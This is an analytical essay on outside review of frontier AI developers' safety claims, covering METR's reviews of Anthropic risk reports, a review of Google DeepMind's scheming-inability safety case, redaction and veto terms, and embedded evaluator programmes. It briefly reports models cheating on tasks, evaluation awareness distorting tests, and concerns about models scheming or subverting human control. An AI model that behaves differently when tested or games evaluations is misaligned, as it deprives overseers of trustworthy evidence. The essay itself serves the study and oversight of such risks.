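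The review's severity ratings can also mislead. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is likely to change the report's key conclusion, and it found no critical issues here. But METR said that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and would have called some issues critical if that information had not been reassuring enough. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that METR found "no critical issues" in a report whose evidence METR considered inadequate.

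### A review based on the report alone

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", so the new rating was more cautious than its own argument. In February, the company had been more confident than its evidence allowed.

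Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence for this claim, but rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each one alone. Four moderate pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if the same error could affect them all. Evaluation awareness might cause such an error, since it could distort both the tests of the current models and the company's experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which is close to the doubt METR raised in March.

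Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summed up their verdict in the section heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". In this fourth round, METR still agreed with Anthropic on the level of risk and still had doubts about the argument for it.

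This agreement is based on less information than the earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked solely from the internal version of the risk report, so they had to trust the company's description of its tests and training. In the earlier reviews, METR learned about the pressure on the chain of thought and the missing survey answer only from information that was not in the reports.

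Anthropic gave its own model more access than it gave METR's reviewers. The August report includes a review by Claude, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic let a copy of Mythos 5 read internal Slack channels, documents and code for that review. The comparison shows how little METR's reviewers had to work with, although a model's review of its own developer's safety argument can't replace an independent one. METR's reviewers expected different terms in future, and METR did receive extensive internal data for the November review of the report's section on automated research.

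### Which version did the reviewer review?

Developers often revise a report after reading a reviewer's criticism. This is one of the main benefits of a review, but it makes the result harder to publish. Readers never learn what was wrong with the original report if METR reviews only the revised one, but a review of only the original criticises the developer for mistakes it has already corrected.

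In October 2025, METR published a single review, which covered the last version of Anthropic's report it had received. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9. In a footnote, METR gave these totals and explained that Anthropic had addressed some of the issues and that others were new. METR did not list the issues that had been removed, so readers can see that the report improved but can't tell how weak it was at first.

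In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the original and later versions of a report. In March it reviewed the sabotage report as it stood on 11 February and the version it received on 3 March. It published another pair of reviews in May, and both times it advised readers to use the review of the original. This is sensible for anyone judging how well a company assesses its own models, because the original shows what the company considered good enough before an outsider objected.

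METR published two versions of its review in May, and a reader of only the revised one would miss two criticisms. Anthropic was expected to clarify that one employee had never directly answered the survey question, so METR dropped that issue. It also dropped a minor complaint that the report omitted the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. METR therefore wrote in the updated executive summary that it had no issues with Anthropic's presentation of the evidence, though a footnote explains that this assumes a correction Anthropic had yet to publish.

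Four significant issues and three minor ones remained in METR's updated review. Anthropic could correct a sentence about the survey fairly easily, but it could not give employees better answer choices after they had responded. Revisions of this kind will tend to remove complaints about wording and leave complaints about method. A company that cites only the updated review can therefore make its report look more careful than it was, even though METR's overall verdict is the same in both versions.

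METR's solution works because it published both reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences. It does depend on the developer making the promised changes.

### Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review with much less developer contact. The review examined a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

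The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and making its tests available to others. But they had to spend much of their effort working out what the safety case claimed. It did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own definition: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model or had written it purely as research. Someone at the company could probably have answered each question in a few minutes.

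The reviewers also challenged the theory behind the argument. Google DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as good at acting covertly as the most skilled humans. This assumed that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two counter-examples, neither of which involved exceptional skill at secrecy. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

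The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one because the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, while Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion definition of severe harm. Both were accidents, and someone causing such damage on purpose would still have to get a harmful change past colleagues. That may require some stealth, but the examples cast doubt on whether it requires the skill of the best human deceivers. Google DeepMind labelled the evidence for its claim about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found little more than a short paragraph of analogy.

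Reviewers can find this kind of weakness without special access, because the argument is published. They could not have found the missing answer in Anthropic's survey from the published text, which said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Barrett and colleagues reviewed a finished public document, so their readers can look up every criticised passage, which METR's readers often cannot do.

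### The comparison with peer review

A developer could object that these disputes are ordinary peer review. Reviewers criticize a paper's small samples and loose wording, the authors fix what they can, and many journals never publish the criticism. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time. If a system card reported that an outside reviewer had found the evidence "inadequate", some readers would assume the model was dangerous, even though METR did not believe it was.

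This is a fair objection to publishing every criticism in a system card. Few readers need to know that Anthropic left out the word "modest". But a journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors deal with the reviewers' objections. Anthropic had no such editor, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months when METR published its review in May. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check. That conclusion seems too strong, since METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Opus 4. But a reviewer that cannot delay a release has to rely on persuasion and publicity, so its criticism needs to reach the public.

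Other scientists can also try to repeat a published experiment, but the public cannot rerun a survey of Anthropic's staff. A House of Commons committee ran into the same problem in November 2026, when it asked Anthropic about redactions in a later METR report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that it could not provide the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A committee that cannot check the evidence itself needs to know about any reservations the reviewer had.

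The risk of confusing the public is real but manageable. Mowshowitz said in just ten words that METR questioned the method and accepted the conclusion. Anthropic could similarly have written of the February report that METR agreed the risk was very low, but only because of evidence missing from the report.

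## METR and Anthropic on whether AI progress had doubled in speed

On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of another section of Anthropic's August risk report, on automated research and development. METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low. But it thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the report's cut-off date, had already crossed one of the company's own thresholds. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that they had not. Both organisations had seen an estimate just below the threshold and disagreed mostly about how to describe it.

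### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July. First, Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. Second, the acceleration must be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

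*Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as calling a doubling a "potential early warning". A doubling would not be a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic is most worried about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and it thought this could produce an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. A doubling is far short of that, so METR could suspect that the models had crossed the threshold and still rate the risk as low.

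The threshold matters because Anthropic plans to complete several safeguards by the time its models reach it. The company intends to fund ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It also wants to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. Finally, it wants to become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to completing all of these. If he was right and the models had crossed the threshold by July, Anthropic was already behind its plan.

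AI can reach this threshold long before it can replace Anthropic's researchers. The company assesses replacement separately, and one of its tests, CoBench, measures the share of problems from Anthropic's past work that a model can trace to their root cause. Model 2, Anthropic's strongest internal model in July, scored 62.8 per cent, and the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. The result is some evidence that Model 2 can't replace the staff, but it doesn't show how much faster they work with its help.

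### The public and private wording in August

In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping up with the models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), published the same day as the report, also described the growing uncertainty and the company's view that the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

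METR read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

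Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, which was that the true figure was probably below 2, and the company admitted to being less confident than before. But "not yet by a factor of 2" fits an estimate of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97, and a company could be equally unsure about either. A policymaker who read the public report would not have known that Anthropic's central estimate was almost at the threshold, or that the company thought the true figure might have passed that threshold.

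Commercial secrecy does not seem to explain the omission. A rival would learn nothing about training a better model from the sentence "our central estimate is just under 2, and we may have exceeded it". Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work, yet the private wording had become public by November. Anthropic may have considered the wording more sensitive in August, or may have wanted to give a clear answer to a yes-or-no question.

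### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the section as part of a larger investigation into how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and published the results of that investigation the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

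METR disclosed two complications. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. A METR team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

Accounts of METR's access to unreleased models differ. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR did not have unrestricted access, which could mean it had limited access. Brinsa writes that METR neither requested nor received access to try them. METR's own description fits Brinsa's account better. In the passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR lists "benchmark scores for internal models" among the data Anthropic offered, but does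 not mention using the models themselves. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's scores for the newest models, and those scores noticeably affected its estimate.

### The estimate of 1.9

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. The original index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

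The unreleased models help to distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one large step when the Mythos models arrived and otherwise the same pace as before. Such a step raises the average rate over any period that includes it, even if progress then returns to normal. The newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible to METR. By Mowshowitz's account, they also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

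METR's other results show how much the estimate depends on the method:

| Method | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

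The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not cover the choice of which models to include or how to model the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Changing how difficulty is modelled moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. METR could not dismiss the extremes as bad modelling, because most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

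The 1.4 in the third row is harder to interpret. METR suggested that the estimate may fall when other companies' models are included because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The last row is a judgement that also draws on interviews and non-public evidence. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. A developer who wrote only that "METR found a doubling" would leave out the range and the dissent.

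All these figures describe performance on well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the answer. METR was unsure how far the gains extended to open-ended work. It also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming too easy for the best models, so the scores may not reflect further improvement.

### Why an estimate just under 2 settles little

An estimate of 1.97 is 0.03 below the threshold. METR's confidence interval for its own estimate is 1.3 wide, more than forty times that distance, and most of METR's alternative methods would be just as defensible. With so much uncertainty, estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same finding, although they are on opposite sides of the threshold.

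The yes-or-no answer conveys little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, and that higher values become less likely along a bell curve, with a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding 2.8. The chance that the true figure is above 2 is then about 40 per cent. If METR's estimate had been 2.1, with an interval of the same proportions, the chance would have been about 65 per cent. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but neither would justify a confident statement about which side Anthropic was on. The calculation also leaves out the uncertainty about METR's method, which makes both answers even less secure.

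The result also depends on the period used for comparison. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledged that Anthropic might have been unusually slow in part of that period, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. But AI may already have sped up progress somewhat by 2025, in which case the estimate understates the acceleration. More benchmark results would not settle which period to use.

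METR's review of the risk report concerned the models of mid-July, while its larger assessment described Anthropic in October. The October estimate of 1.9 therefore cannot by itself show how much progress had sped up by July. The private August figures are better evidence for July because they describe that date, and they also came closest to 2.

### How much of the acceleration was due to AI

A clear doubling alone would not satisfy the policy's second condition, because Anthropic could also have sped up by buying more computing power or hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

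Anthropic's staff also disagreed with one another about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that staff often used to skip testing an idea if it would have taken a day or two to code, and that with AI's help they now tested far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

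The threshold can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, AI alone must double the pace of progress. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed in METR's estimate, it has raised the pace from 1 to 1.72 (80 per cent of 0.9 is 0.72). At that share, Anthropic's total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 to meet the threshold. On a looser reading, the total pace must double and AI must plausibly be the main reason. METR's overall judgement of about 2, mostly due to AI, would then be enough.

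Cotra appears to favour the looser reading, since she concluded that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Her reading fits the words "plausibly attributable", but Anthropic's August report used the phrase "attributable to" for a doubling caused by automation, and that wording could also support the strict reading. A company should say which reading it intends if it wants outsiders to be able to check a threshold.

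Readers may also confuse the pace of AI progress with the speed of individual researchers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra shows how this figure and METR's estimate of about 2 could both be true.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI progress depends on two inputs, better methods and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if each input used to provide half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster does not speed up discovery by the same amount. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally,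 so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast.

Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. This is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but the model is very simple, and she says much higher or lower figures are plausible. The model is better evidence that the two numbers are compatible than that either is right.

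### Whether a company must show that it is below the threshold

The data cannot show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold of 2, so whether it should have acted depends on what it has to prove. "Not yet" was a reasonable answer in August if the company must act only once the evidence shows that it has probably crossed the threshold. If it must act unless it can confidently rule out a crossing, the same estimate should have led it to act. METR's finding that a crossing was "plausible" would matter a great deal under this second rule and much less under the first.

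The second rule seems better suited to an early warning. A false alarm would mainly cause Anthropic to complete safeguards it already planned, while a late alarm would leave it without them just as its research was speeding up. However, such a rule could apply far below 2. Given a range of 1.1 to 2.9, even an estimate of 1.5 might leave a doubling plausible, and a company might then have to act on very weak evidence. Anthropic could address this by stating in advance how likely a crossing must be before it acts, such as 25 or 50 per cent. An outside evaluator could then disagree with the company about a probability rather than about whether "not yet" was a fair description.

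Anthropic had changed its wording by November. Cotra reported that, in the week METR published its findings, the company stated in its S-1 (the document a US company files before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This gave investors a clearer warning that Anthropic was close to the threshold than the public risk report had given readers in August.

### What Anthropic redacted

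The public can examine some of METR's reasons for thinking that progress had sped up, but much less of its evidence about the cause. METR published its analysis of AECI scores and some of what it learned from interviews, so readers can dispute the method behind the 1.9. The redactions cover most of METR's best evidence. Cotra notes that they include its reasons for believing that AI is largely responsible for the current pace, which leaves readers little to examine if they doubt the 80 per cent.

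METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see the detailed analysis behind it. METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but that the table and its notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which makes the report far more useful than one with undisclosed cuts.

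Someone who saw all the evidence, including what was redacted, might still be unable to say whether the figure was above or below 2. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, and he may be right.

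Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy as responsible scaling officer, wrote on X that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

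That is a serious reason, especially for a safety evaluator. If METR published which techniques had produced the largest gains, other companies could copy them, which would speed up the progress METR was assessing. The reason is weaker for an overall figure that does not reveal how Anthropic achieved it, such as the central estimate in the private August report. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material described techniques and how much gave only overall figures. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

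By December, Anthropic no longer disputed the overall estimate. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that had asked for the full text, White (2026) repeated METR's finding of "around twice the rate" and wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White did not say in the letter whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

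## Who may edit, redact or block an evaluator's report

Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence from the November 2026 assessment, but METR was free to tell readers about the cuts. Not every evaluator has that right. Before getting access, an evaluator usually signs a contract that gives the developer some editorial control, meaning the power to edit, redact, delay or block the report. Some contracts include a publication veto, which lets the developer stop a report from being published.

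### From non-disclosure agreements to vetoes

METR, then called ARC Evals, ran its first pilots with AI developers in 2023 under non-disclosure agreements. It later said it had also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. An evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement needs the developer's consent to publish anything it learned in confidence.

OpenAI kept similar terms for years. METR opened its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, by disclosing that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol the following June opened with the same disclosure (METR, 2026). A communications team usually protects a company's reputation, while identifying secrets is something lawyers and engineers can do. Even so, OpenAI approved a post that reported a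 record rate of cheating by its model.

Readers learned what METR had cut from its earlier report on GPT-5 through a comment on the forum LessWrong by Sato, who works at METR. Sato wrote that METR had removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report to OpenAI, and details of an "assurance checklist". The checklist sets out assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm, such as that it has not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions.

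METR's first review of Anthropic, in October 2025, also went through a publication review under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had an "informal understanding" that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not approve or reject conclusions. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the review. In practice this was a factual check, in which a developer may correct errors and flag secrets but may not change conclusions. However, because the understanding was informal, METR would have had little recourse if Anthropic had objected to a conclusion.

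In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) stated the terms more explicitly. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which METR attributed to the review process still being a pilot. Anthropic used its editorial control only once, to have METR reword its description of a minor issue so that it revealed less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR said it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

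Seven months later, Anthropic still had a veto over METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing, and that they had made minor changes in response to its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new programme for evaluators.

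It is reassuring that Anthropic allowed these reviews to be published, but we cannot tell from them how often developers use a veto, because a blocked review would not appear among them.

### What a veto does to silence

A veto also changes what readers can infer when an evaluator has published no objection. Suppose 10 per cent of 2,000 new models pose a high risk, and an evaluator objects to 80 per cent of the high-risk models and 10 per cent of the low-risk ones. It then objects to 160 of the 200 high-risk models and 180 of the 1,800 low-risk ones. If it publishes every objection, readers see none for the other 1,660 models, 40 of which are high-risk. A reader who sees no objection can therefore lower their estimate of the chance of high risk from 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent.

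If developers block three quarters of the objections and nobody outside finds out, the number of models without a published objection rises to 1,915, of which 160 are high-risk. The absence of a published objection then lowers the chance that a model is high-risk only to about 8.4 per cent, so it gives the reader almost no information. A reader who doesn't know about the blocking will still believe the figure is 2.4 per cent and will underestimate the risk by a factor of about three and a half.

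This assumes that developers block serious and trivial objections equally often. If they blocked the serious ones first, silence would be worth even less.

The harm comes mostly from the secrecy. Suppose the evaluator may at least announce that it is reviewing a model, and developers block only objections. Readers could then treat a missing review as an objection, and 160 of the 340 models that draw objections (47 per cent) are high-risk. Developers might also block some favourable reviews to protect secrets. If they blocked one in ten of those, a model with a missing review would still have about a 29 per cent chance of being high-risk.

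In March, Anthropic could block METR's review of the report, but it allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way. This permission mattered because METR could have told people to expect a review before Anthropic blocked it.

### Joint texts and silent exits

Anthropic could edit METR's summary in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, but METR had the right to approve the final text, so it did not have to put its name to anything it considered false. The summary may still leave out things METR wanted to say, and readers can't see what either side gave up to reach an agreed text.

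METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had a different weakness, because it let developers withdraw without any public notice. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. When a report like this doesn't mention a company, readers can't tell whether METR never approached it, it declined, or it left after seeing what METR was going to write.

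A company that can withdraw without public notice can hide more than Anthropic could with the veto it had in March, including the fact that there was anything to block. One argument for allowing this in a pilot is that a company may agree to try an unfamiliar process only if it can leave without embarrassment. But the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave, so those that stay will tend to look better than the industry as a whole.

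METR also admitted that it had withheld some unflattering claims from the report. The admission is useful because readers now know that the full assessment was probably less favorable than the published one, though they don't know by how much.

### The right to say what is missing

By November 2026, Anthropic exercised control over METR's work through redaction. METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed. METR published its review of the risk report the same day under the same terms, and described in it every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

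A right to redact "any non-public information" is very broad, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. METR's right to disclose that a conclusion rests on redacted evidence makes this tolerable, because readers can then give the conclusion less weight or ask the company for more information. The disclosure is still crude, because it need not reveal whether the redacted evidence made the risk look higher or lower.

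In its pilot with OpenAI, announced on 16 November, Apollo Research obtained a further protection that bars OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes "meta-transparency" rights, which let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

The rule about unfavourable findings will be hard to enforce. For example, a finding that a model learned to deceive during training may well include details of the training method. OpenAI could object to the details, and Apollo would have to argue that the real objection was to the finding. Because the rule depends on the company's reasons, someone has to judge them, and ideally there would be a way to publish the finding without the sensitive details.

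The table runs roughly from the most developer control to the least.

| Work | What the developer could do | What protected the evaluator or its readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2023 pilots | Withhold consent to publish under a non-disclosure agreement | Little; METR later disclosed the agreements and its poor access |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Require approval by OpenAI's communications and legal team | A note at the top of each report |
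| METR's review of the misalignment section (October 2026) | Veto the review or redact any part of it | A statement that Anthropic had redacted nothing and no conclusions had changed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 summary (September 2026) | Edit METR's draft | METR's approval of the final text |
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Leave without public notice | METR's admission that it had withheld some unflattering claims |
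| METR's two November 2026 reports on Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | The right to disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI (from November 2026) | Redact, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | The right to explain the conditions and limits of the work |

The middle of the order is debatable. A developer that can edit a summary has more influence over its wording than one that can only leave, but a developer that leaves removes the whole summary.

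### Four criteria for judging a redaction

An evaluator who has seen the full text can also tell the public whether the developer's own redactions were fair. Anthropic asked METR to do this for the pilot risk report in 2025, using four criteria:

- *Scope*: what kind of information the developer removed, and how much.
- *Justification*: whether the evaluator agrees with the reasons the developer gave publicly.
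- *Balance*: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- *Materiality*: whether any redaction bears on the evaluator's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the cuts in the pilot report small and reasonable. The cut material covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could be confident that the rest of the text was complete.

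The process also improved the public version. METR thought that one group of redacted details mattered to its assessment because they helped to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. It recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, but it did not publish the figure.

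METR applied the same criteria to the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

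These are small corrections, but they show why someone outside the company should check the labels. A reader who sees only a black bar cannot tell whether it covers intellectual property or other commercially sensitive material.

However, the criteria cover only text that a developer wrote and then removed. This is a large gap, because a developer can avoid the criteria by leaving an awkward fact out from the start. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit from the Opus 4.6 report what it had told METR in private correspondence. In May, METR again did not assess whether leaving out non-public evidence was appropriate. Yet the most misleading omission in that report was of this kind, because the report never mentioned that the employee had not directly answered the survey question.

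The materiality criterion is also narrow, because it covers only disagreements. Hidden evidence matters just as much when it led the evaluator to agree. The November terms are better on this point, since they let METR disclose whether any finding depended on redacted information.

### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators see far more confidential material than someone who tests a model over the internet, so the publication terms matter more. Anthropic describes its programme as a substitute for publishing everything. It gives evaluators deep access and relies on them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It asks them to have expertise in how evaluations go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

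Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff had received company hardware, workspace and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Five days after the announcement, METR published the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which the new policy did not cover and which Anthropic could still have blocked under the older terms.

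Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Transluce and Goodfire both build tools for understanding how AI models behave. OpenAI set out protocols on settling disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, including "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, such a period gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it publicly.

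Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project, in which Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Transluce published the conditions its staff would work under before it had any findings. That timing is good because nobody can suspect it of describing the conditions to suit the results.

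OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots and the choice of partners but argued that the pilots fell short of the pledge. Apollo's announcement supports him, since it refers to "scoped rules of access". OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different promise that is easier to keep, the White House accord under which AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

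### Employees who talk to evaluators

A contract about publication doesn't help if the evaluator never learns an important fact. Interviews with a developer's staff can reveal such facts, but only if staff believe they can speak freely. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic for permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its assurance checklist, so it could compare their accounts. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

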